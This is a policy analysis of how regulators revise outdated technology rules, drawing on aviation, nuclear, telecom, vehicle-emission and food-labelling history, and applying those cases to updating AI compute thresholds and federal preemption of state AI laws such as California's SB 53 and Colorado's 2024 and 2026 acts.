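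Agencies hear about problems with their rules mostly from the companies that the rules cover. Nearly three-quarters of the EPA's changes to its chemical testing rules came from negotiations with manufacturers, and the agency often published the new wording without explaining it. Wagner and colleagues warn that such revision may favour well-organised groups over the wider public. A developer that found an AI reporting duty unworkable would presumably call the agency within weeks, but nobody would have the same financial reason to report one that was too weak.

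These results fit McGarity's narrower claim better than his general one. Agencies constantly make small repairs, often within months, but a change that costs powerful companies money can take years. The results also don't show how long a failing rule stayed in place, because Wagner and colleagues counted revisions, not the time each rule spent out of date. Changing an AI threshold would be a small edit with large consequences, so an analyst should expect it to go slowly unless the affected companies are content with it.

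### Supersonic flight

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over US land in response to sonic booms, the thunder-like noise that supersonic aircraft make on the ground. In a 1964 test, the government had exposed Oklahoma City to several booms a day for six months, and about a quarter of the residents told interviewers that they could not learn to live with them.

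The ban limited speed, although the problem was noise. That made little difference while every supersonic aircraft was loud. In 2003, a team led by Northrop Grumman, working with NASA, flew a fighter jet with a reshaped nose and showed that an aircraft's shape could soften its boom. From then on, the FAA had reason to think that a noise limit might protect people on the ground just as well as a speed limit, but it kept the speed limit.

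The ban on supersonic flight over land helped keep itself in place. Manufacturers had little reason to build a quiet supersonic airliner that could not legally fly at supersonic speed between New York and Los Angeles, and without such aircraft the FAA had little data for setting a noise limit. Few people lobbied for a change because hardly anyone had a product to sell. In 2018 Congress required the FAA to reconsider the ban every two years from the end of 2020, but the agency could comply by reviewing the evidence and keeping the ban.

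In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and put an interim noise standard in its place. The FAA had to do this through rulemaking because the order could not itself change the regulation. The permanent noise standard is not due until June 2027. If the rule became outdated in 2003, correcting it will have taken 24 years even if the FAA meets that deadline. Someone who thinks the 2003 test proved too little could count from a later date, but the ban would still be a clear case of calcification.

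A computing threshold has the same weakness as the speed limit. Computing power stands in for what a model can do, as speed stood in for noise, and engineers can break the link in both cases. The evidence would be easier to collect for AI, though, because a company can legally build a powerful model below the threshold and let others test it.

### Reactor licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licenses reactors partly under rules that date from 1956. Those rules developed around large reactors cooled by ordinary water, the only type American utilities now run. Companies that want to build small reactors, or reactors cooled by molten salt or gas, have had to work out which requirements apply to them and ask for exemptions from the rest.

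In January 2019 Congress told the commission to write new rules that would suit any type of reactor, and gave it until the end of 2027. The staff sent the commissioners a draft of about 1,200 pages in 2023. Reactor developers complained that the draft was more burdensome than the rules it was supposed to improve on, and a year later the commissioners ordered substantial changes. The commission published its formal proposal in October 2024, nearly six years after Congress asked for it.

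This delay came mostly from inside the agency, where a staff used to one technology had to decide what safety meant for a dozen others. White House review did not cause it, because the NRC is an independent commission, and such commissions were exempt from review until Trump extended the requirement to them in February 2025. AI regulators could have much the same difficulty defining safety if a new kind of system replaced today's large models.

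In May 2025 Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations and issue final rules within 18 months, by November 2026. The deadline would force the commission to decide faster than it had before. But a hurried rewrite could remove requirements that still protect the public along with those that are no longer useful.

Exemptions have made the old rules less harmful than their age suggests. In December 2023 the commission used them to approve construction of a test reactor cooled by molten salt, the first reactor not cooled by water to get a US construction permit in decades. High building costs have also held back nuclear power, so better licensing rules alone would not have produced many more reactors. An AI rule could likewise let the agency grant exemptions while it worked on a full revision. Exemptions can only loosen a rule, though, so they would not help with a threshold that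 failed to cover dangerous models.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules bar internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them down or charging them for priority. The FCC's power to impose such rules depends largely on how it classifies internet access under a 1934 statute. The commission can regulate access strictly if it is a "telecommunications service", like a telephone line, but has much less power if it is an "information service".

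The FCC chose the strict classification in February 2015, the lenient one in December 2017 and the strict one again in April 2024. Each vote was three to two, with the president's party in the majority. The technology changed little between the first two votes.

The commission took only about nine, seven and six months to move these high-stakes rules from proposal to final decision. In 2017 it received nearly 22 million comments, and Cohen and colleagues note that millions of them were fakes submitted by a campaign that broadband companies had secretly organised. So McGarity's claim about high-stakes rules has exceptions. When a majority of commissioners have already decided what they want, the procedure may not slow them down much.

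The FCC reversed its rules after changes of president, and each reversal also undid whatever the previous commission had got right. These changes followed elections more closely than they followed evidence, so they are not a sign of amendability. The FCC's average correction time would therefore look impressive but mean little.

A federal appeals court ended the cycle on 2 January 2025. It held that internet access is an information service under the best reading of the statute, so the FCC could not impose the 2024 rules. Supporters of the rules chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court. Unless a court later takes a different view, only Congress can now give the commission that power, so a policy that used to change too easily is now very hard to revise.

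### What now limits agencies

The net neutrality ruling relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the June 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. For the previous 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, so an appeals court could uphold the FCC's strict classification in 2016 and largely uphold the lenient one in 2019.

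An agency therefore has less freedom to adapt an old law to a new technology by reinterpreting it. Judges may still give weight to the agency's view, but Mark and Scher note that this depends partly on whether the agency has been consistent over time. An agency that changes its interpretation as it learns could lose some influence in court.

*Loper Bright* matters much less where a statute explicitly gives an agency a choice. If Congress let the Secretary of Commerce define "frontier model", judges would check that the Secretary had stayed within that power and given good reasons, but they would not choose the definition themselves. Explicitly letting an agency change a named number is probably the safest form of delegation.

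The major questions doctrine also limits agencies, by requiring clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied it in 2022 to stop the EPA from using an old provision on power plants to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a system of government approval for AI models, and conclude that no existing agency could create one without a new statute. Changing a threshold within a system that Congress had approved would be a smaller step and easier to defend.

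The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a new rule by a simple majority in each chamber, with no filibuster in the Senate, if the president signs the resolution or Congress overrides a veto. The agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. Presidents rarely sign resolutions cancelling their own agencies' rules, so rules are most likely to be cancelled just after a change of president, when the new Congress can still cancel those from the last months of the old administration. Congress cancelled one rule this way before 2017 and 16 in 2017 and 2018.

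The Congressional Review Act bars agencies from reissuing a cancelled rule in "substantially the same" form without new legislation, but it does not define that phrase. In 2017 Congress cancelled a package of FCC privacy rules for internet providers. The commission later adopted a rule on reporting data breaches that resembled one part of the package. A divided appeals court upheld the new rule in August 2025, partly because the bar applied to the package as a whole.

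That reasoning might not help with a single number. If an agency lowered an AI threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 and Congress cancelled the change, the agency could not be sure whether 3 × 10^25 was different enough to be allowed. It might leave the old threshold alone for years. A bare majority of senators can cancel a rule, but restoring it by statute would usually take 60 votes. An estimate of how long an agency needs to correct a rule should therefore include the chance that Congress removes its power to make the correction.

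Congress could remove some of the other obstacles when it writes an AI law. Mark and Scher want it to exempt AI approval rules from parts of the usual procedure, including White House review. Cohen and colleagues propose a streamlined procedure for digital technologies in general that would let regulators adjust requirements repeatedly as they learn. Both ideas would save months, but a faster procedure would also let a new administration weaken a rule faster. The case for an exemption is stronger when the statute limits how far the agency can change the number and specifies the evidence it needs, as Arnold and Bernardo suggested for updates to definitions.

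### How California and the EU update their thresholds

Earlier versions of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general issue regulations adjusting which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists the removal among several changes made to answer opponents' concerns. The attorney general also enforces SB 53, so there was a reasonable argument against letting the same official decide whom it covers. Colorado, by contrast, made rulemaking mandatory under its 2026 AI law.

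Instead of that power, SB 53 relies on yearly advice to the Legislature from the California Department of Technology. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports. The department usually oversees the state's own computer projects, so it may need outside help to judge how much computing a dangerous model requires.

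The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model has to assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, a legal instrument that changes details of an EU law without a new law. The table compares the steps.

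| Step | California, SB 53 | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for a misfit | Department of Technology, which reports every year | Commission, with advice from a panel of independent scientists |
| Starting a change | A legislator introduces a bill | The Commission drafts a delegated act |
| Consultation | Committee hearings in both houses | Experts from the member states, and normally four weeks of public feedback |
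| Approval | A majority in both houses and the governor's signature | Parliament and Council have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time |
| If the approving bodies do nothing | The old threshold stays | The new threshold takes effect |

Suppose California's department recommends a lower threshold on 1 January 2027. A legislator could introduce a bill by February, the Legislature could pass it by September, and the governor could sign it by October. The law would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the recommendation, but a two-thirds vote in each house could make it effective immediately. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026, so a year is realistic for a bill with strong support.

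The attorney general might not have been much faster. California agencies must take comments on a proposed regulation for at least 45 days, and a state office then has 30 working days to review it. With time for drafting and answering comments, the change could easily have taken six months to a year. California mainly gave up reliability, because the Legislature can receive good advice every January and not act on it.

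The harm from waiting depends on how fast developers learn to train models with less computing. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says training efficiency doubles about every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when the threshold was right would need about 6 × 10^25 a year later and about 2 × 10^25 after three years. If the threshold took a year to correct, the law would therefore miss some models it was meant to cover, and after three years these would include models trained with only a fifth of the computing that the law assumes.

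In the EU, the Commission would probably need three to six months to draft an amendment and consult on it, followed by the three to six months for objections. The EU's fastest route would therefore take between six months and a year, which is only slightly quicker than California's. But once the Commission has acted, the amendment takes effect unless a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council blocks it. A qualified majority here means 72 per cent of the member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population.

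The European Commission can also designate an individual model as posing systemic risk even if its developer used less computing than the threshold, for instance after a warning from the scientific panel. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk. The threshold therefore creates only a presumption, so an outdated threshold does less damage than in California, where the law's main duties do not apply to a developer that stays below 10^26 operations, however dangerous its models are.

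All of this depends on whether the Commission wants to act. It can raise the threshold as easily as lower it, and it may face more pressure to raise it, because ordinary models will pass 10^25 operations as computing gets cheaper. The scientists on the panel can warn the Commission about a dangerous model, but the Commission doesn't have to respond. In California, by contrast, any legislator who reads the department's report can introduce a bill to change the threshold, even if the governor and the legislative leaders would rather leave it alone.

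## What federal preemption did to later revision in other technologies

If Congress replaced SB 53 with a federal ceiling, California's legislators could no longer revise the rules themselves. Revision would depend on federal institutions, which might be slower than the states, or quicker if an agency had the power to act. Congress has overridden state law on several earlier technologies, and their histories show whether the rules became easier or harder to change afterwards.

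*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, finds that Congress usually preempts state laws to keep conflicting rules from splitting a national market, to stop one state from setting policy for the whole country, or to draw on federal expertise. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) covers some of the same material and concludes that Congress should divide authority in small steps. The cases in both papers contain a good deal of evidence about how long corrections took, though neither paper measures this. The table lists five of these cases.

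| Subject and year | What states could no longer set | What applied instead | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1935 | Terms of wholesale sales across state lines | Regulation by a federal commission | Retail prices and most decisions about power plants |
| Car emissions, 1967 | Standards for new vehicles | Federal standards | Rules for vehicles in use; California could seek waivers |
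| Airlines, 1978 | Rates, routes and services | Mostly competition | Airport zoning, liability for damaged luggage and much else |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Labels on packaged food that differ from the federal one | A mandatory federal label | Enforcement, safety warnings and, until 2010, restaurant menus |
| Labels on genetically modified food, 2016 | Their own labelling rules | A weaker federal disclosure rule | The option of copying the federal rule |

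### Cars and the California waiver

California set the country's first limits on car exhaust in the 1960s because of the smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits and then argued that California was a special case. They began asking for a national standard once New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own limits. In 1965 Congress gave the federal government power to set standards, and in 1967 it barred states from setting their own.

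The 1967 law made an exception for any state that had adopted exhaust standards before 30 March 1966, which only California had done. California's members of Congress won the exception partly by offering the state as a laboratory for the rest of the country, according to the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*. California adopts a standard and then applies for a waiver, now from the EPA. The EPA must grant the waiver unless California was arbitrary in judging its standards protective enough, does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or has set standards that conflict with federal requirements, such as giving manufacturers enough time to prepare.

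Congress later revised this arrangement, first expanding states' authority and then restricting it. At first, each California standard had to be at least as strict as the matching federal one, but a tighter limit on one pollutant could require a looser limit on another. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to judge California's standards as a package. It also let other states adopt standards identical to California's, with two years' notice, because many could not meet federal air quality targets without cleaner cars. In 1990 Congress barred all states, including California, from regulating new locomotives and small farm and construction engines. In 2004 it stopped other states from copying California's rules for the small engines used in lawn equipment.

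The standards themselves changed much more often. Carlson (2008), in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, counts at least nine rounds of revision, in which California typically acted first and the federal government followed within a year or two. Between the mid-1960s and 1990, these rounds cut the main exhaust pollutants by more than 90 per cent. The EPA usually went first on heavy diesel trucks, however, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

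Carlson argues that letting one state set its own standards works better than letting all fifty do so, or none. If a California standard proved too expensive or technically impossible, officials could find that out before the rest of the country adopted it. If it worked, federal officials could copy it with some confidence. Carmakers had to design for two standards at most. The idea seems sound for products that companies build once and sell everywhere, although it makes national progress depend heavily on one state's interests and competence.

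California's ability to revise its vehicle emission standards also depends on the EPA, which must grant a waiver from federal preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) lists more than 100 requests since 1967, of which the EPA had refused only one. By 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards. But approval could be slow. California requested a waiver for its electric truck rule in December 2021 and waited more than 15 months. Its request on nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles took 35 months and was approved in January 2025, after the standards were meant to begin with the 2024 models.

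As with net neutrality, decisions on greenhouse gas waivers became partisan and changed more because of elections than because of new evidence about cars. The EPA refused California's first request in 2008, under President Bush, and granted it in 2009, under President Obama. It withdrew a later waiver in 2019, under President Trump, and restored it in 2022, under President Biden.

#### The fight since 2025

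In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three waivers it had granted under Biden. One allowed California to require that all new cars sold from 2035 be zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids. Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel all three, although the Government Accountability Office had advised that waivers were not rules and the Senate Parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, had agreed. Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, calls Congress's decision to disregard the Parliamentarian "highly unusual". Trump signed the cancellations on 12 June 2025.

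In the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025), Trump read the Congressional Review Act's bar on "substantially the same" rules as ending "for good" any waiver that would amount to an electric vehicle mandate. Courts may read the bar more narrowly, as one did in a case about the FCC's data breach rule.

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them 17 years old, and another two in July. California sued over the first four. On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell blocked the EPA from treating them as rules. Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers* explains that under the EPA's theory, an agency could relabel almost any decision as a rule, send it to Congress and avoid court review. The administration appealed, and senior Republican senators asked the appeals court on 4 November to overturn the ruling. *Republicans ask appeals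 court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Senate had by then effectively run out of time to vote on the four, and that California's separate lawsuit over the 2025 cancellations was still pending.

For about forty years, the waiver made car standards easier to tighten than a plain federal ceiling would have, because federal officials nearly always granted it. If the 2025 cancellations survive in court, Congress will be able to remove a waiver much more easily than it can restore one, even though the text of the waiver provision will not have changed.

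### Electricity and airlines

Cities regulated electricity at first, and states began to take over in 1907. As companies learned to send power over longer distances, more of it crossed state lines. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not set the price of power that a local company sold into Massachusetts. No federal body could set such prices either until Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935. The act gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and left retail sales to the states.

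This division let each level of government revise its own part. In 1996 the federal commission required utilities to open their transmission lines to competing generators, about 13 months after proposing the rule. It relied on the 1935 act's ban on undue discrimination, so it did not need a new law from Congress. Around the same time, roughly two dozen states decided to let customers choose their electricity supplier. California suspended customer choice in 2001 after shortages and soaring wholesale prices, while Texas went ahead with its own version. A national retail policy would have exposed every state to California's mistake.

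Policies that crossed the boundary between state and federal authority became harder to change. To get a new gas-fired plant built, Maryland guaranteed its developer a fixed income, whatever the plant earned in the wholesale market. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme in 2016 because it effectively replaced a federally approved wholesale price. Maryland could still subsidise power plants in other ways, but it could not change the boundary.

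Before 1978, a federal board controlled airline fares and routes between states but had no power over flights that stayed within one state. Airlines that flew only within California or only within Texas charged roughly half as much as interstate airlines for similar distances. The difference was powerful evidence that federal regulation kept fares high. The Airline Deregulation Act removed most of that regulation and barred states from replacing it with rules relating to airlines' "rates, routes, or services".

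Airlines could then change their fares and routes without a regulator's approval, so there were no official prices to go out of date. This made fares about as easy to revise as possible, but rules on how airlines treat passengers became harder to write, as New York discovered.

In February 2007 an ice storm left passengers stuck for hours on grounded aircraft at Kennedy Airport. New York passed a law requiring airlines to provide water, food and working toilets after three hours on the ground, and it took effect in January 2008. In March 2008 a federal appeals court struck it down because federal law bars states from regulating airline services. The US Department of Transportation, which had kept its power to ban unfair practices, introduced a national limit on such delays in April 2010. This was 38 months after the storm, compared with 11 months for New York's law. But the federal rule covered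 passengers in all fifty states, and the department could write it without waiting for Congress.

### Food labels

By the late 1980s many states were considering their own food labelling laws, and manufacturers asked Congress for a single national law. State officials feared that federal rules would be weak and enforced from far away. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 set strict federal requirements that states could enforce but not alter. Fu and Phillips-Robins treat this as a typical successful bargain, in which each side gets something it wants.

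The bargain did not produce quick revisions. An advocacy group asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1994 to add artificial trans fats to the label, and the requirement took effect in 2006. The same group asked for a line on added sugars in 1999, and large manufacturers did not have to print one until 2020. In the meantime, no state could require either line. These delays show that a national rule can be slow to change even when an agency has the legal power to revise it, as the FDA did in both cases.

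The 1990 act left restaurants largely uncovered. New York City used that gap to make chain restaurants post calorie counts in 2008, and California and other places passed similar laws. The restaurant industry then supported a national rule, which Congress enacted in 2010 for chains with at least 20 locations and the FDA did not enforce until 2018. Calorie posting became national law only because the 1990 act had left cities and states free to try it first.

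Genetically modified food is a harsher example. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014 that took effect on 1 July 2016. Within the month, President Obama had signed a federal law overriding it. Congress was also reacting to other states. About half the states were discussing similar proposals, and Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough others joined. Scientists also broadly agreed that the foods posed no additional risk, and many people thought a prominent label would mislead shoppers.

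The federal ban on state labels applied at once, but the Department of Agriculture did not issue the replacement rule until December 2018 or make it mandatory until January 2022, so for five and a half years no law required any label. The rule also exempted highly refined ingredients, such as some sugars and oils, if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. In October 2025 a federal appeals court held that the exemption was a legal error. Because of the ban, a state that noticed the error in 2018 could not have corrected it with its own labeling law.

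Fu and Phillips-Robins rightly cite Vermont to show that Congress can respond quickly when a state goes too far, which weakens the claim that Congress must preempt AI laws now or lose the chance. But Congress moved fast to remove a strict rule that a national industry disliked. None of the five cases shows it moving that fast to strengthen a weak federal rule, although the delay mattered less in the labeling case if the labels were pointless to begin with.

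### The case for dividing authority step by step

Bullock mainly argues that nobody can work out in advance which parts of a new technology the states should regulate. Ten years after the first homes had electric light, nobody could have known about regional grids or wholesale markets. If Congress had barred the states from regulating electricity then, the federal government would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines. Congress instead acted in 1935, by which time courts had exposed a particular gap and people understood the industry well enough to describe it.

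A few years after the Wright brothers' first flight, no one could have said who should regulate jet noise around airports, because there were no jets or modern airports. Courts, agencies and legislatures worked out an answer over several decades. Bullock argues that every important technology usually compared with AI, including railways and nuclear power, went through a similar process.

He draws four rules for AI preemption from this:

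- Congress should override only as much state law as its own policy replaces. A federal bill that protected whistleblowers and required developers to publish safety information would displace state laws on those two subjects and leave self-driving cars alone.
- The categories of state law should be fairly narrow, and Congress should understand what is in them.
- If Congress wants no regulation at all in some area, it should decide that openly, as it did for air fares, and not block the states while promising to write rules later.
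- The law should leave room for Congress and the states to keep adjusting the boundary.

The third rule matters most for how easily rules can be revised later. Companies that face a growing number of state laws have a reason to support a federal one, and legislators who want safety rules can offer preemption in exchange. If Congress preempts state laws before it passes safety rules, the companies lose that reason. The states also stop producing evidence about which rules work. Both effects would make a later federal rule less likely, and legislators would have less experience to draw on if they did pass one.

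Bullock overstates the historical case when he calls gradual division "the only sensible approach that exists". The cases show that Congress usually proceeded this way, but they don't show that acting earlier would have been worse. Carmakers in 1967 would probably have adapted to a single national standard, and nobody knows how clean cars would be today if they had. Gradual division also took decades in most of these cases. Bullock thinks even three years of preemption may be too long for AI, so a process that takes thirty years is not obviously a good model for it.

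Still, the histories support a more modest version of his argument. Congress knew what airline fares looked like without federal control because two states had already tried it. For nutrition labels, it had many state proposals to compare. Fu and Phillips-Robins similarly suggest that the best time to preempt is after conflicting laws have begun to multiply but before companies and officials have built too much around them.

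### The case for preempting early

That last condition supports the best argument on the other side, which is that state rules also become entrenched. California kept its special status for sixty years largely because it had written its standards before Congress acted. Bullock concedes that premature regulation can lock in bad choices and that this risk strengthens the case for acting early.

When many states copy the same mistake into law, each one also has to correct it separately. Suppose four states adopt the same flawed duty for AI developers, and each takes two years on average to correct it, independently of the others and at a constant rate. On average, the first correction would come after about six months and the last after 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) years, or a little over four. With ten states, the last would take nearly six years.

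A company that follows one procedure for the whole country generally has to satisfy the strictest state. If the duty is too weak, people everywhere are better protected once the first state strengthens it, which takes six months. If the duty is too strict, the company has to wait for the last state to relax it, which takes more than four years. A Congress that took three years to correct either kind of mistake would tighten the duty more slowly than the states and loosen it faster. These numbers are invented, and the gap would narrow if states copied one another's corrections, but the pattern helps explain why developers tend to prefer one federal text and supporters of stricter rules tend to prefer the states.

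Supporters of early preemption can also argue that Congress may not get many chances to enact it. Bullock accepts that polarization makes it harder to pass a series of narrow preemption laws now than in the last century. If a deal is available now and Congress waits until it knows more, it could end up with no deal.

The same polarization would make an early federal law hard to amend, so someone who doubts that Congress can pass a second preemption statute in 2030 should also doubt that it can fix the first. The argument therefore holds only if the early law gives an agency real power to correct it. Electricity suggests that this can work for many decades, but nutrition labels show that the agency may take twenty years to use the power. Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn that a single national regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so companies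 that ask for one federal rule may not get light regulation.

### Floors, ceilings and waivers

The design of a preemption clause determines who can correct each kind of mistake. The table assumes that the federal law sets a duty that companies nationwide must meet.

| Design | The federal duty is too weak | The federal duty is too strict | A state's own duty is too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Any state can add to it, or federal lawmakers can strengthen it | Only federal lawmakers or the agency can relax it | That state can relax it, or Congress can override it |
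| Ceiling | Only federal lawmakers or the agency can strengthen it | Only federal lawmakers or the agency can relax it | The state cannot have one |
| Waiver | An eligible state can add to it if the agency agrees | Only federal lawmakers or the agency can relax it | That state can relax it, or federal officials can refuse or withdraw the waiver |

A federal ceiling bars states from imposing stricter duties. This benefits companies when the state duties are mistaken, but it doesn't make the federal duty easier to relax, and everyone depends on one institution to fix the federal duty if it is mistaken. A federal floor lets states add stricter duties, so they can correct a weak federal rule, though they can also make mistakes of their own. Rules are therefore easier to tighten under a floor, which matters most when a weak rule could permit irreversible harm.

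A waiver falls between the two, and how close it comes to a floor depends partly on who carries the burden of proof. Under the car law, the EPA "shall" grant California's request unless it finds one of the listed faults, so the burden is mostly on the agency. Federal law on appliance efficiency also lets states ask for exemptions, but the state has to prove "unusual and compelling" interests. The Energy Department rejected California's request on washing machines in 2006, though an appeals court later faulted its reasons. Carlson cites appliances as a field where Congress has shut out all fifty states and might do better to let one of them regulate.

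The waiver clause should also specify what happens if the agency does nothing. California could not enforce its standards while the EPA considered them, so inaction had the same effect as refusal. A clause that approved a state's request automatically after, say, 120 days could save the state two years or more, judging by the nitrogen oxide case.

#### How to tell which design a bill uses

A bill's text is a better guide than its title or its sponsors' speeches to whether it sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules, since drafters can call almost anything a national standard. A floor normally includes a sentence preserving state requirements that are "more stringent" or give "greater protection". A ceiling forbids state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, as the medical device law does, or "not identical to" them, as the nutrition law does. A bill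 can set a floor for one subject and a ceiling for another, so the reader has to check each clause.

The words that connect the ban to its subject can matter even more. A ban on state laws "relating to" a subject blocks far more than a ban on laws that "conflict with" a federal duty, which leaves most state law in force. In 1992 the Supreme Court read "relating to" in the airline act broadly enough to stop states from policing misleading fare advertisements. A 1975 law similarly bars state rules "related to" fuel economy. In 2019 the federal highway safety agency decided that this covered any limit on carbon dioxide from car exhaust, because burning less fuel produces less of it. The agency later withdrew that reading, but an AI bill with the same wording would be open to the same dispute.

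Finally, the bill should specify when preemption starts. The law on genetically modified food displaced Vermont's rule immediately and left an agency to write the replacement. To avoid such a gap, the bill could let each state law stand until the federal rule on the same subject takes effect. That would also give the companies that asked for a national rule a reason to help the agency finish it.

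## Whether states correct their own AI laws

A federal floor lets states strengthen a weak national rule, but this helps only if state legislatures revise their laws. Defenders of state AI laws tend to assume they do, since each of the fifty legislatures can amend its own laws while Congress is deadlocked. Colorado is the best test case because it has already replaced a major AI law, although it did so before any company had to comply with the original.

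### Colorado's two AI laws

Colorado's legislature passed its first AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, on the last day of its 2024 session. The act applied to organisations that develop or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which roughly meant AI systems unlawfully treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic.

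Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, almost immediately signed a letter promising to revise it.

Colorado took two years to repair its AI law. Talks failed in the regular session of 2025, and Governor Polis called a special session that August. Simon counts four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists in *Colorado's AI Act*. Lawmakers announced a deal, but lobbying ended it within half a day, according to a Denver Post report republished by the Miami Herald as *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). After five days of negotiation, lawmakers gave up and postponed the act's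 start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

Polis then asked a working group of business, technology, labour and legal representatives to draft a replacement, and released their framework in March 2026. On 9 April xAI sued, arguing among other things that the 2024 act violated its freedom of speech. The company also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past injustice. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, and on 27 April the court approved a pause in enforcement.

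Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 on 7 May and the House by 57 to 6 on 9 May, according to the bill's official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate accepted the House's amendments on 12 May, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. The new law applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision about a person in one of seven areas, including employment, housing and insurance. The table compares its main duties with those of the 2024 act.

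| Requirement in the 2024 act | What the 2026 law did with it |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Dropped, though older anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| Run a risk-management programme | Dropped |
| Assess a system's likely impact | Dropped |
| Report discrimination risks to the attorney general | Dropped |
| Tell people that AI is involved in a decision | Kept |
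| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Let the person correct wrong data | Kept |
| Let the person ask for human review | Kept, where "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement by the attorney general alone | Kept, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |

The 2026 law also specifies how courts should divide the blame when a developer's system leads an employer to discriminate. A developer is generally not liable if the employer used the system in a way the developer neither intended nor documented.

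#### The rules due by January 2027

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives the attorney general until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what a company must tell a person after a decision goes against them, and on how correction and human review will work. The attorney general may also define "materially influence" more exactly, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Since that phrase largely determines which systems the law covers, the attorney general can correct part of the law's scope without a new bill.

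Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August, revised them on 6 October and took comments until 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this promise does not bind anyone later. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

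The law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, but a company that violates them that month may face no penalty. The court order of 27 April also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same session. It bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI appears to have until 28 days after the final rules to make that request, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* showed no request by mid-November.

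### Learning or yielding

Colorado may have noticed a mistake in its AI law and fixed it. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the new law shifts the focus from the technology to its outcomes. Reed Smith (2026) reports that supporters told a Senate committee the working group had spent six months and hundreds of hours on the draft. A coalition of unions and consumer groups called the result "a good first step". xAI's lawsuit can't explain the new law's content, because Polis released the framework before the company sued.

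But there is good evidence that the state yielded to pressure. Polis set up the working group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, according to Route Fifty's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026). The group met in private, and its members repeatedly urged legislators not to change its draft. Rodriguez privately tried to restore the impact assessments, but start-ups and their investors objected, and he dropped the idea to save the deal. Polis had also supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes. President Trump criticised Colorado's act in an executive order in December 2025, while the group was still working.

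PYMNTS gives the new law too much credit for focusing on outcomes. The 2024 act already covered the same kinds of decisions, and the legislature removed the duty aimed most directly at preventing a bad outcome, discrimination. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told the Denver Post that assessments can prevent bias before it affects anyone. Under the new law, a rejected applicant has to notice the problem and complain.

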